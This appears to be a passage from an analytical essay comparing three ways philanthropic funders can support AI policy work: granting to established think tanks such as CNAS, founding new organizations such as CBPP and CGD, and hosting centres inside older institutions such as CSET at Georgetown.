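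A well-known institution can also serve as a place to meet. Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center $400,000 over two years for AI policy seminars. According to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center*, the funder hoped the series would inform decisions in Washington and help it identify influential experts. A seminar series can do both without producing a notable publication, so its value is especially hard to judge from outside.

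Open Philanthropy funded Matt Sheehan's AI research at the Carnegie Endowment for two years from March 2022, and gave a smaller sum for it in 2025. About a year passed between the planned end of the first grant and the start of the second. Carnegie presumably found other money for Sheehan's work in the meantime, which a new organization with one large donor might not have been able to do.

Carnegie also helped develop "if-then" safety policies, in which an AI company commits to stronger protections if its models reach a stated level of danger. Berger and Emily Oehlsen name Carnegie as a contributor in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay from the funder's last year under its old name. They say they have funded some but not all of the work on their list, and they don't specify which. The example is therefore better evidence that an old institution can do useful work on extreme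 risks than that the funder's money caused that work.

The Federation of American Scientists used an award from another donor to bring security and technology experts together, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*. The award should have ended by about mid-2026, but the federation was still working on the subject that summer, when it launched a new round of its AI safety policy fellowship. More than 3,700 people applied, according to the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

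The fellows write proposals that an agency could act on. One memo deals with an executive order on advanced AI. The order gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) a part in setting secret tests for dangerous cyber abilities and the final decision on which models meet the threshold. Under the memo's proposal, the Defense Department would assign the testing to research centres that already work for the government and have secure facilities, and the NSA would keep the final decision. The memo estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. Such proposals require detailed knowledge of how government works, though the memo's existence doesn't mean that any official has adopted it.

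### Objections and replies

Established institutions charge overhead, a portion of each grant that pays for rent, accounting and management. If a think tank adds 25 per cent to the cost of research, for example, a $1 million grant buys $800,000 of research. Supporters can reply that overhead pays for the press officers, editors and event staff who make the institution useful. New groups also have such costs, whether they pay them directly or through a fiscal sponsor's fee. This argument is weaker for a small project that uses few of these services but pays the standard rate.

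A more serious worry is that the researchers have their own priorities. CNAS has replaced "safety" with "security" in the title of its project, which now aims partly to preserve America's advantage in computing hardware. A funder afraid of a reckless race between the United States and China might regret paying for that. But the project's page now mentions misaligned AI systems and loss of control, which the 2022 announcement did not. The new emphasis on competition also doesn't clearly conflict with the funder's wishes, since Berger and Oehlsen consider it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI.

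The funder's broader answer is that it wants some disagreement. Berger and Oehlsen write that in the early years they supported many people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies, and they call this "a feature of our approach, not a bug". They mention two papers from groups they had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other, from RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Both findings can inform a funder that is unsure about the risks.

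This defence works better for research than for influence. A mistaken paper may do little damage if others correct it, but if a respected institution persuades Congress to adopt a harmful policy, it can't easily undo the result. The funder can reduce this risk by choosing the person as well as the institution, as it did with Danzig, whose views it already broadly shared.

Other donors have their own interests. A fund run by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave CNAS $156,770 to improve how the government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI (Founders Pledge, *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*). *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report (2025), credits Founders Pledge with making it possible, although CNAS also lists the report under the project that Coefficient Giving supports. These two donors want similar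 things, but a weapons manufacturer or a foreign government might prefer that the same researchers work on something else.

Supporters of established institutions say a mixture of donors protects research because no single donor can dictate the conclusions. A large donor can still influence what is studied, however. Brookings reported in the 1980s or early 1990s that the MacArthur Foundation's purposes "have been made integral to our research planning", according to a history of the grants quoted by Soskis.

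Displacement is harder to answer. If the institution would have paid for some of the work anyway, the grant frees that money for other uses, and the funder gets less additional AI research than it paid for. If CNAS would have found half the money for its project elsewhere, for example, a $5.1 million grant would add only $2.55 million of AI work, and each additional dollar of work would cost the funder two dollars. The freed money might do some good in another field, such as shipbuilding research, but the funder meant to pay for AI research.

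The usual reply is that nobody else was paying for the work. That is plausible for 2017, when a think tank had little reason to spend its scarce unrestricted money on studying how people might lose control of advanced technology. By 2026 AI had become a central concern of American security policy, and CNAS could probably have raised part of the money elsewhere or moved its own staff onto the subject. The project therefore looks like a worse use of money at renewal than at the start, unless the funder uses the grant to steer staff towards risks that other donors neglect.

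Even in the Nunn-Lugar case, it is unclear whether the foundations' grants were necessary. Brookings also used its own endowment to develop cooperative security, so some of the work might have gone ahead without the grants. Soskis listed as unresolved whether Carter and his colleagues could have done their research with support from their universities alone. Outsiders usually can't see what an institution would have spent without a grant, and its staff have a strong incentive to tell a donor that the money is essential.

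The last objection is that an established institution's AI programme ends when the grant does. The institution will survive losing one donor by moving its staff to subjects that someone else will fund. Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation for American Innovation an exit grant only 13 months after the first AI grant. A new organization founded to work on AI can't drop the subject so easily, although it may have to close.

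The expertise of the people a grant supports can outlast the grant. Perry later became Secretary of Defense, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for carrying out the Nunn-Lugar programme, so two researchers the foundations had supported went on to run the policy from inside the government. It is not yet known whether CNAS's AI work can survive without this funder, whose June 2025 renewal lasts three years.

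## The case for founding new organizations

Funders usually found an organization because they want work done that no existing institution is doing. The drawback is that someone has to define the job, find a leader and persuade that person to leave a secure post, and the new group may still fail.

### Funders as founders

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, collected cases in which a donor took the lead in creating a non-profit that later became important. He described them in *Funder-Initiated Startups*, an essay from Open Philanthropy's early years. He had expected non-profits to resemble companies, which entrepreneurs usually start and investors join later, and the number of exceptions surprised him. The Gates Foundation was integral to creating GAVI, which pays for vaccines in poor countries. The Sandler Foundation helped found the news organization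 ProPublica and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Ed Scott, a software entrepreneur, helped start at least four groups concerned with global poverty and health.

Karnofsky also skimmed the Wikipedia pages of ten major American think tanks. Funders seemed to have played a major role in starting five of them: Brookings, Cato, Demos, Heritage and Roosevelt. He found no such role at the American Enterprise Institute, the Manhattan Institute, Hudson, the Urban Institute or the Economic Policy Institute. He used a loose test, counting a think tank if it began as a foundation, if a foundation conceived it, or if a philanthropist co-founded it.

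It is easy to read too much into this count. Karnofsky picked names he already knew, and even in a random sample, five out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. The count also covers only important think tanks, so it doesn't show how many of the think tanks that donors start become important, which is what a funder needs to know. If donors had started half of all think tanks, including the forgotten ones, we would expect five out of ten even if their involvement made no difference.

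He offered four possible reasons for the pattern and called them speculative. Investors all want returns, but philanthropists want very different things, so a person with an idea for a non-profit may not write it up until a likely donor appears. A non-profit also can't use early sales to grow strong enough to bargain with funders. Its founder takes a large financial risk with no chance of getting rich, which particularly deters experienced people whose careers left them few savings. And someone who sees a well-funded non-profit doing valuable work badly may join it to try to improve it, where a businessperson would start a competitor. That would give an organization with an imperfect leader more time to recover.

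Most of this is especially true of AI policy, where one funder supplies so much of the money. Anyone with an idea for an AI think tank knows whom to ask, and if that funder isn't interested, the think tank may never be founded. The funder therefore influences which groups exist even when it never proposes one itself.

Karnofsky still concluded that founding an organization was "something of a last resort", because it was likely to take much more work than supporting an existing one.

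### A quick answer to Reagan's budget

Open Philanthropy commissioned histories of two think tanks that began with a funder's idea. Suzanne Kahn's *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities* describes one that started with very little money.

In 1981 the Reagan administration used budget reconciliation, a procedure that gets around the Senate filibuster, to push deep cuts to anti-poverty programmes through Congress. The groups defending those programmes knew the committees that wrote welfare law, but most did not know how to work within the budget process. The Urban Institute and Brookings mainly wrote long studies of policies already in force. Several large poverty research organizations depended on federal contracts, which the administration was also cutting.

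Dick Boone, who ran the Field Foundation, held meetings that year about what had gone wrong. The participants concluded that nobody could analyse a budget proposal quickly and reliably enough to affect the vote on it. Boone and his associate Rob Stein wanted a new organization to do this, and they considered only Robert Greenstein to lead it.

The Field Foundation had already tried Greenstein out. He had run the federal agency responsible for food stamps until Reagan took office, and three days after he left, the foundation hired him for a small project on food aid, with two other staff. Greenstein recalls that Senator Bob Dole, a Republican, asked him to write one or two pages by the next day on the most damaging proposed cuts. Dole took the analysis to the White House budget director and told Greenstein a day later that half of the food stamp cuts had been dropped. Kahn's only source for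 this story is Greenstein, but it shows the kind of work the foundation believed it was funding.

The foundation gave $175,000 (roughly $600,000 today) to start the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) and $150,000 for its second year. Boone let Greenstein decide whether to build the new capacity inside an existing organization, and Greenstein chose to start a new one. The second grant came with a warning that the next would be "substantially lower", so CBPP had to find other donors. Boone helped by writing to foundations and introducing Greenstein to their staff. The Ford Foundation, wary of looking partisan, waited until CBPP had proved itself. By the mid-1980s CBPP had an annual budget of more than $500,000.

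CBPP grew slowly and had only 12 to 15 staff after ten years. Even so, it came in the top ten when the political scientist Andrew Rich surveyed congressional aides and journalists in 1997 about the most influential think tanks. It had also become the leading advocate of expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the incomes of low-paid workers.

Kahn attributes CBPP's success above all to Greenstein, and then to the political moment. Stein told her that nobody would have funded this kind of budget work before Reagan's election, though the skills to do it existed. Kahn also credits flexible funding. Stein had learned from Boone that a think tank funded only by project grants can do good projects but can't innovate. Kahn adds to earlier accounts that the centre habitually acted on criticism. In 1990 a consultant hired by the Rockefeller Foundation judged its work on state policy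 much weaker than its national work. CBPP appointed a new director for state policy, who abandoned the old approach and built a network of state groups. By the time Kahn wrote, that network accounted for about half of CBPP's work.

### A large pledge for development research

The Center for Global Development (CGD) began 20 years later with far more money. Ed Scott had become interested in poor countries' debts after watching a television documentary in 2000. According to Soskis's *The Founding of the Center for Global Development*, Scott first wanted to fly former presidents around the world to persuade rich countries to forgive the debts, and had no plan for a think tank.

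In the summer of 2001 Scott met a group of former officials and campaigners in Washington. One was Gene Sperling, who had directed the National Economic Council under President Clinton. As Scott remembers it, Sperling told him the White House had never had anyone to turn to for credible information on development. Scott held further meetings, and two advisers recommended Nancy Birdsall to him within an hour of each other as the person to lead a new centre. She was then at the Carnegie Endowment and had held senior posts at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Scott began by paying for a book on debt relief, which Birdsall co-wrote.

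In November 2001 he pledged $25 million, or roughly $45 million in today's money. He directed $5 million to the Institute for International Economics, an established think tank that housed CGD for its first six months and guaranteed its lease. The other $20 million was for CGD, over a planned five years.

The size of the pledge made it easier to hire. Todd Moss, a researcher at CGD, told Soskis that good people won't leave the World Bank or a university for an employer that might be unable to pay them in two years. CGD soon recruited William Easterly, who had been at the World Bank, and Steve Radelet from the Treasury. The money also let Birdsall turn down work that didn't fit. Think tanks in this field can easily become like consulting firms, bidding for one short government contract after another. An outside evaluation found that Britain's Overseas Development Institute had this problem.

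The Overseas Development Council, a Washington think tank founded in 1969, closed at the end of 2000 after the Ford Foundation withdrew its support. Birdsall had sat on its board and declined an offer to run it. She concluded from its closure that talented people would not join a new centre unless it looked likely to last.

The council's closure also complicates the argument for founding new organizations. A former researcher at the council wondered whether Scott would have paid to revive it if its funders had supported it a little longer. Interest in poor countries rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush soon expanded aid. Fred Bergsten, who ran the institute that housed CGD, thought the council had deteriorated too far to save. If he was wrong, an established institution with a new leader might have done much of what CGD did.

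Soskis's interviewees also praise Scott for leaving the decisions to Birdsall. He told the staff that they were the policy experts, and they could go ahead with ideas he thought stupid. But Birdsall's freedom depended more on Scott's restraint than on the terms of the gift, since he chaired the board and paid out the money quarterly as needs arose, up to $5 million a year. He had refused to put the centre permanently inside Bergsten's institute partly because its existing board would have left him a smaller role.

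Open Philanthropy later made a rough estimate that CGD had produced at least ten times as much value for the world's poor as it had spent. In its write-up of a $3 million general support grant to CGD, Open Philanthropy (2016) acknowledged that CGD's influence is hard to trace to clear humanitarian results. It based its case on CGD's apparent effect on decisions involving billions of dollars.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on how much credit the think tank gets. Suppose a centre spends $100 million over its life and plays some part in decisions that do $10 billion of good. It has returned ten times its cost if it deserves 10 per cent of the credit, but has only broken even if it deserves 1 per cent. Few outsiders could tell which of the two was true.

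### Two histories of success

Both histories concern organizations that did well, which is partly why Open Philanthropy chose them. *The Founding of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities*, the post introducing Kahn's study, lists CBPP's apparent success and unusually clear track record among the reasons for commissioning it. Open Philanthropy had already decided to support CGD by the time the CGD history came out. None of the commissioned studies listed in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* is devoted to a funder-founded think tank that failed.

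The features that successful think tanks share may not explain their success. Suppose donors start 20 think tanks, each with a strong leader and flexible money, and two succeed. A historian who studies only those two will find a strong leader and flexible money in both, but the 18 failures had them too. The effect of a strong leader is especially hard to test, because people tend to judge leaders by how their organizations turned out.

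The funder did try to learn from disappointments. In October 2019 it recommended $100,000 for CGD to study its past influence, including cases where policy ideas had not yet yielded results, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Global Development* (2019). The study could show why some of a successful centre's proposals fail, but not how often new centres fail.

Soskis offers some comparison by describing organizations near CGD that did less well. The Wolfensohn Center for Development opened at Brookings in 2005, when interest in development was still high, and closed in 2010, so good timing was not enough, even with a famous host. The evidence on hiring is stronger than the rest because people who saw the pledge work described how it did so. An analyst deciding whether to leave a permanent job will care how long the money will last, whatever happens to the employer later.

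The two cases suggest different answers to how much money a founder needs. Karnofsky (2016), in a post with the same title as Soskis's history, *The Founding of the Center for Global Development*, pointed out that CBPP seems to have had a unique purpose from the start, while CGD entered a field where others had similar missions. A large pledge may matter more in a crowded field, because the new group has to draw good people away from rivals. Open Philanthropy doubted that grants as small as CBPP's could have a similar effect today, even after adjusting for inflation.

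Both leaders already knew the officials they hoped to influence, because Greenstein had run a federal agency and Birdsall had held senior posts at two development banks. In AI training, the funder has had success with founders who lacked that kind of experience. Berger gives the example of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It was a side project run by some students when it received its first $250,000 in 2019, and it became one of the funder's most important grantees. Students can learn to run a training course as they go, but they would find it much harder to get a senator to ask them for a two-page memo by the next day.

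### Three young groups in AI policy

The AI policy groups are younger than the two think tanks in the histories, and their influence is harder to establish.

Rethink Priorities launched IAPS to reduce the risks from the most advanced AI systems. According to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, the institute would carry out long research projects and produce quick briefings on whatever decision-makers needed at the time. It would also help bring people into AI governance and coordinate their work. The quick briefings would fill a gap similar to the one CBPP filled in 1981. Like CGD, IAPS began inside an organization that could handle its administration.

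Its best-known technical proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, describes a way to check that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that no other machine can reply in its place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method needs no satellite receiver and doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

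The Chip Security Act, introduced a year later, is closer to this proposal than to the broader hardware controls from CNAS and RAND. This similarity doesn't show that the proposal influenced the bill, since other researchers were discussing similar methods.

The credit is also hard to divide between old and new organizations. Aarne, who worked with IAPS, wrote CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* with two others, including Tim Fist, who was then at CNAS and later moved to the Institute for Progress. A funder that supported all three organizations was partly paying for the same small group of experts, some of whose work appeared under an older institution's name. If the paper did influence Congress, nobody can say how much of the effect came from CNAS's name and how much from the experts.

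CLTR set out to improve how the British government prepares for extreme risks, which often no department had taken responsibility for. *Future Proof* (2021), which it produced with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, recommended a chief risk officer for the government, among many other changes. In December 2022 the government published a resilience plan that promised a new head of resilience, a similar post but less independent than the one CLTR wanted. CLTR's influence on the plan is uncertain, because the pandemic had just given ministers a strong reason to reorganize and many others were advising them.

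In 2024, CLTR proposed that Britain set up a system for reporting incidents in which AI causes harm or nearly does. CLTR had identified a real problem early, but one report was not enough to solve it, and at the end of 2025 Coefficient Giving still counted AI incident tracking and reporting among the large gaps in the field.

The Institute for Progress has the clearest outside evidence of the three, although it doesn't concern AI. Watney and Alec Stapp founded it to work on policies that speed up or slow down science and technology. In September 2023 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, announced a partnership with the institute to test new ways of awarding the foundation's money. The announcement shows that a federal agency chose to work with a think tank less than two years old, but not that the experiments improved science.

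Coefficient Giving says the institute has "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning that the institute brought about policies that would not otherwise have happened. The funder had supported the institute from early on, and said this when announcing that it had hired Watney. It may well be right, since it has seen the work closely and has now trusted Watney with its American AI policy grants. But an outsider can't check the claim without knowing which policies it refers to.

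None of the three is a clear example of the founding that Karnofsky described. Rethink Priorities launched IAPS, and Watney recalls the funder backing his institute early, when it was "just getting off the ground". These cases support the claim that early money can help a capable founder. They are weaker evidence on whether a grantmaker can think of a missing think tank, recruit someone to run it and get a good result. CSET is probably a better test of that, but it had Georgetown's help.

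### From last resort to "part of our jobs"

Coefficient Giving is now much keener on founding new organizations than Karnofsky was. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2025), wrote that most of the activities that would help with transformative AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received few promising applications. He proposed what he called active grantmaking, in which the funder's staff define a project that would fill a gap, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and reshape the plan around their own strengths. Muehlhauser said the funder had done this several times, he thought with great success, but that it took much more staff time than judging applications. He was advertising for recruiters to help.

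Watney took a similar view when he joined in July 2026. He wrote that AI would require capable institutions, "many of which don't exist yet", and that philanthropy had a critical role in cultivating them. Two months later, Coefficient Giving described helping to create missing organizations as "part of our jobs" and, on the same day, launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organizations.

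According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build the organization. Exceptional teams can get $20 million to more than $200 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, CBPP's first grant would fall in the lowest band and CGD's pledge in the highest. Applicants don't need a legal entity for the smallest grants, and they can ask for more once the work is going well.

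Tailwind has a list of initiatives but also accepts other ideas, and its main concern is catastrophic risk from AI, not public policy in general. Muehlhauser's earlier list of gaps gives a better sense of the policy work that the funder thought was missing:

- policy development, advice and advocacy in important countries that other groups neglect
- ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis
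- a sturdier system for tracking and reporting AI incidents
- technology for verifying that countries are keeping to an AI treaty
- better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and advocacy for them

The list was only a sample, but it doesn't include a general AI think tank in Washington. Most entries are for specialized bodies, and the one most like a think tank would work in other countries. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* draws its comparisons from aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. Some of these are public authorities. A philanthropist could pay people to design such a body for AI and show that it works, but only a government could give it legal powers.

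The backgrounds Tailwind asks for are also mostly technical or entrepreneurial, including machine learning, secure hardware and software, auditing, and experience building organizations. It does not ask for government experience, which both Greenstein and Birdsall had. Watney is separately hiring policy entrepreneurs for the American AI policy team, so his programme may be more likely than Tailwind to produce the next Washington think tank.

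Karnofsky objected that founding organizations took too much work. It still does, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. A grantmaker with a modest budget in a small field could once spend those hours supporting a good existing group instead. But a funder that expects to commit more than $1 billion in a year may run out of existing groups that can use the money well, and then it must either found a new one or leave the work undone.

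That argument is strong for treaty verification, where few organizations exist, but weaker for AI policy in Washington, where several think tanks already compete for the same analysts. Project Tailwind's staff consider talent the main bottleneck. If a new think tank spends $3 million a year on ten analysts, and six of them leave other AI policy groups that can't replace them, the field gains four analysts at $750,000 each instead of ten at $300,000. A new group does better if it attracts people who would otherwise have stayed in government or industry, as CGD did when it hired from the Treasury and the World Bank.

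Coefficient Giving tells prospective founders to talk first to anyone who may already be doing the work. It warns that some projects may fit better in an established organization than a new one, because an established organization can offer expertise, relationships, reputation and economies of scale. It also invites founders to propose a new team inside an existing organization.

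## The case for a new centre inside an old institution

The funder of a hosted centre chooses a leader and agrees on an agenda, while an older institution supplies the name, premises and legal standing. The host employs the staff, so the centre doesn't need its own charity registration or payroll. Its analysts can approach officials under a familiar name, and the funder still gets a group dedicated to its subject and led by someone it trusts.

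The host gains researchers, publicity and a new subject, usually without spending much of its own money. But this also means the host has promised little, and it may not owe the centre any support once the original donor leaves.

### Why Open Philanthropy backed CSET

Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing demands for action on AI, and thought the results would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. It therefore wanted officials to have good advisers for the long run, a natural aim for a funder that doesn't yet know which policies to support.

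Open Philanthropy also worried, in agreement with Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, that the national security community often paid too much attention to technological superiority and equated it with security. A country with the best technology can still suffer accidents with it, as well as what Danzig called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system but not in any single part. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of the way countries had adapted to new technology. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races, and a country striking first because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It believed that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

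Jason Matheny had the right background to raise this with officials. He had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him and concluded that they respected him and found him credible. It kept their names private, so outsiders can't verify this conclusion. Still, asking them was sensible, because CSET would have to convince people like them.

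Matheny also shared Open Philanthropy's interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. He had worked in global health for years and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that supports research on growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy thought nobody else combined this outlook with such strong government experience.

He had already assembled a team. William Hannas had been the lead analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source intelligence unit. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, and Dewey Murdick had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy itself, then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing. Georgetown's name and five years of guaranteed money probably both helped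 to attract them, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

The funder called the grant "an excellent bet" under its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures in return for a few very large successes.

### The four stated risks and what happened

Open Philanthropy's first concern was that it might be too early for a think tank on advanced AI, which was so poorly understood in 2019 that there might be nothing useful to tell anyone. But CSET found readers quickly. By its 2021 renewal, it had produced more than 120 reports, and the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and Congress's research service had cited its work. The National Security Commission on AI had also cited it, although that citation counts for less because Matheny was a member.

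The concern was still partly right. In an interview that CSET published in 2025, Toner said analysts once had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic AI and abstract speculation about advanced systems. She said it had only recently become possible, in many cases, to do concrete work on advanced systems. CSET could give useful advice in its early years, but it had less to offer on the dangers that had motivated the grant.

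The funder also feared that CSET might bring on heavy regulation too soon by drawing attention to AI and security. The most important government action close to CSET's work came in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. CSET had published an influential paper on AI chips in 2020, and some of its former staff were at the National Security Council by 2021. CSET plausibly had some influence, though many other people were working on the same problem. Even if it deserves part of the credit, it is unclear whether the controls do more good than harm. They may slow a rival with weaker safety standards, or they may intensify the race that Open Philanthropy was worried about.

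The third risk was dependence on Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left, it would have to reconsider its support. He left for the White House in 2021, less than halfway through the five-year grant. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another three years of general support, meant particularly for CSET's work on security and AI.

Murdick, who was already on CSET's staff, became interim director, as CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick* records, and then took the post permanently. He led a team of about 60, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*, and later moved to another job at the university. Toner replaced him in September 2025, as CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced. All three leaders belonged to the founding team that the funder had assessed in 2019. The funder had worried about losing the first of them, but its grant had also paid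 for colleagues who could replace him.

Matheny's departure even served one of CSET's aims, preparing people for important government jobs. By 2021, other former staff had gone to Congress and the White House science office, and current staff were working as fellows in the legislative and executive branches. A think tank that succeeds at this will keep losing good people, so it needs several people who could run it.

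The last risk was that CSET would run into the unexpected problems that new organizations face. It seems to have avoided the worst of them, since it had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021, though money problems are the most likely to return.

### Other donors

The Hewlett Foundation, which also supports education, the environment and other causes, was an early second donor. Its *Georgetown University for the CyberAI Program* describes a two-year, $2 million grant from November 2019 for research on AI and cyber security, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. The foundation also lists a later grant of $275,000 for one year from October 2024. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave CSET $250,000 for the same programme.

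CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors into bands by amount given, and Open Philanthropy is alone in the top one. Google.org and the Musk Foundation are among six donors in the next band, from $1 million to just under $10 million. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia have given less. If the bands are lifetime totals, the donors other than Open Philanthropy gave between about $8 million and $66 million in total. Open Philanthropy's published grants total roughly $102 million, so its share would be between about 61 and 93 per cent.

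The 2021 money was supposed to last through 2025. CSET was still publishing in August 2026, and it now runs a membership programme for companies, foundations and individuals. Because it depends on money from outside the university, its funding is less secure than Georgetown's age would suggest.

### Influence on policy

CSET calls itself the largest organization in the world working on AI policy research. Its most prominent recent project, described in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military to identify its suppliers. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the findings. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, then gave the main speech at a conference based partly on the research. CSET says the project informed congressional oversight of chip exports, and that its work on biotechnology directly informed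 a national commission's final recommendations.

These claims come from CSET, and no outside evaluation has measured its effect on policy. Its access to the people it was founded to advise is easier to check, and it clearly has that access. Toner testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025 and, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*, to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. The advisory board CSET set up in October 2025 includes Alan Estevez, who had overseen the chip export controls at the Commerce Department. This access is a real achievement for an organization less than eight years old, but a committee can ignore the advice of an expert it invites.

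### Towards the funder's concerns, and away from them

Some of CSET's recent work is close to what Open Philanthropy had in mind. In summer 2025, CSET held a private workshop on using AI systems to automate AI research and development. Such automation could speed up progress so much that people would struggle to oversee it. The participants disagreed strongly, and CSET tried to identify what they agreed on and what evidence might settle their disagreements. Toner, who had previously run CSET's multimillion-dollar programme of technical research grants, plans more work on the most advanced AI systems.

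Her other priorities for 2026 are the American and Chinese technology industries, the responsible use of AI by the US military and allied agencies, and a tool for tracking scientific research. CSET's first spring symposium, in 2025, was titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". *Outpaced*, a CSET report from August 2026, recommends changing the security approvals that delay the delivery of new technology to American forces. The report aims for delivery that is secure as well as fast, but its subject differs from the original worry about officials who equate superiority with safety.

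CSET's funder also wants democracies to stay ahead in AI, so this mixture doesn't mean that CSET has turned against it. CSET has no house view, and its researchers can disagree on contentious questions. In 2025, for example, three of them argued publicly against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, though CSET itself doesn't lobby. Murdick presented the researchers' freedom as a strength, because they could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. CSET looks like a national security think tank for which catastrophic risk from AI is one subject among several, so only part of a general support grant will go to the risks its funder cares about most.

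### The Wolfensohn Center

James Wolfensohn ran the World Bank until 2005, then looked for a new way to work on global poverty with his wife, Elaine. The couple founded a short-lived development centre at Brookings, which he paid for. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about the centre (Gertz and Linn, 2017), says they chose Brookings for its network, its reputation, its ability to bring important people together, and its working administration. Wolfensohn had been a Brookings trustee since 1983. Brookings was also starting a programme on the world economy and wanted to strengthen its research on development.

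The Wolfensohn Center for Development opened in July 2006 with four staff. It studied how to expand successful aid projects and why young people in the Middle East struggled to find work, a subject that drew far more attention after the Arab Spring. It was also an early advocate of regular meetings of G-20 leaders. Governments began holding these in late 2008, but the financial crisis had given them an urgent reason to meet, so the centre's share of the credit is uncertain.

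Gertz and Linn, who worked at the Wolfensohn Center, say it closed in 2011, a year later than Soskis says. His contrast with the Center for Global Development is also weaker than it seems, because the Wolfensohn Center was temporary from the beginning. When Brookings announced Wolfensohn's first gift in 2005, it described the planned centre as a five-year, $10 million project. At the launch, Brookings said he had promised to raise at least $10 million and give at least half of it himself. The centre closed after about five years, as the original plan implied. Gertz and Linn don't say whether anyone tried to extend it. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that the work was poor, and stronger evidence that a hosted centre lasts only as long as its own funding.

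A hosted centre can close without endangering its host because the two have separate budgets. Brookings's other scholars didn't depend on the roughly $2 million a year that the Wolfensohn Center had planned to spend. When such money runs out, the host can retire the centre's name and keep the people and subjects it wants. Homi Kharas, a senior fellow at the centre until 2010, later became codirector of Brookings's global economy programme, according to *The Imperative of Development* by Gertz, Kharas and Linn. Johannes Linn, who had directed the centre, kept a non-resident post. Brookings kept some of the expertise, but the Wolfensohns lost the centre devoted to their agenda.

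An independent think tank that loses its only large donor must replace the money or lay off its staff. That risk gives its leaders a strong reason to raise money early. The Center for Global Development had attracted $24 million from other donors by 2006. The leaders of a hosted centre may feel less pressure to raise money, since some of their staff can expect to find other work with the host.

### Compared with paying the host directly

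Open Philanthropy could have given Georgetown's existing professors grants for AI research. The professors could have started sooner, but most would have had other duties, and few would have shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks. With a centre, the funder could back a particular leader and pay for full-time staff, but it had to wait while Matheny hired them.

A new centre is harder to test cheaply than an existing researcher. Open Philanthropy committed five years of funding to CSET at the start, whereas it had tried out CNAS with small grants. But a funder could avoid such a large first grant to an AI centre by paying for preparatory work first. Wolfensohn gave Brookings $1 million for a year of such work before the centre there opened.

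The host institution must also be interested in the centre's subject. Nancy Birdsall suggested the Carnegie Endowment as a home for what became the Center for Global Development, but its president wasn't very interested. Fred Bergsten considered housing it permanently at his own institute, then decided that trade and monetary policy would always overshadow development there. A centre on AI catastrophe could have the same difficulty at a defence think tank whose main donors care about ships and missiles.

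### Compared with founding an independent group

A university gives a young research group practical advantages besides its name. US immigration law exempts universities from the annual cap on H-1B visas for skilled workers, so they can hire foreign specialists without entering the lottery that most employers face. Georgetown's rules on financial conflicts of interest apply to CSET, which also keeps an internal register of its employees' outside interests. An independent group would have to write such rules itself and persuade outsiders that it follows them.

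The university charges overhead for its services. American universities often bill federal agencies more than half of a project's direct costs, although foundations usually negotiate much lower rates. The published grant records don't give the rate for CSET. If Georgetown added 10 per cent to direct costs, the first $55 million would pay for $50 million of work. At 50 per cent, it would pay for about $36.7 million, and more than $18 million would go to overhead. An independent group would have overhead too, so the extra cost of using a university is only the difference between the two.

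University hiring can also be slow. A centre may need the administration's approval for new posts and may have to fit salaries into pay scales designed for academics, which makes it harder to compete with technology companies for staff. CSET's growth to more than 50 people suggests that these rules weren't a serious obstacle at Georgetown, but they might be a bigger problem for a centre with less money or a less helpful dean.

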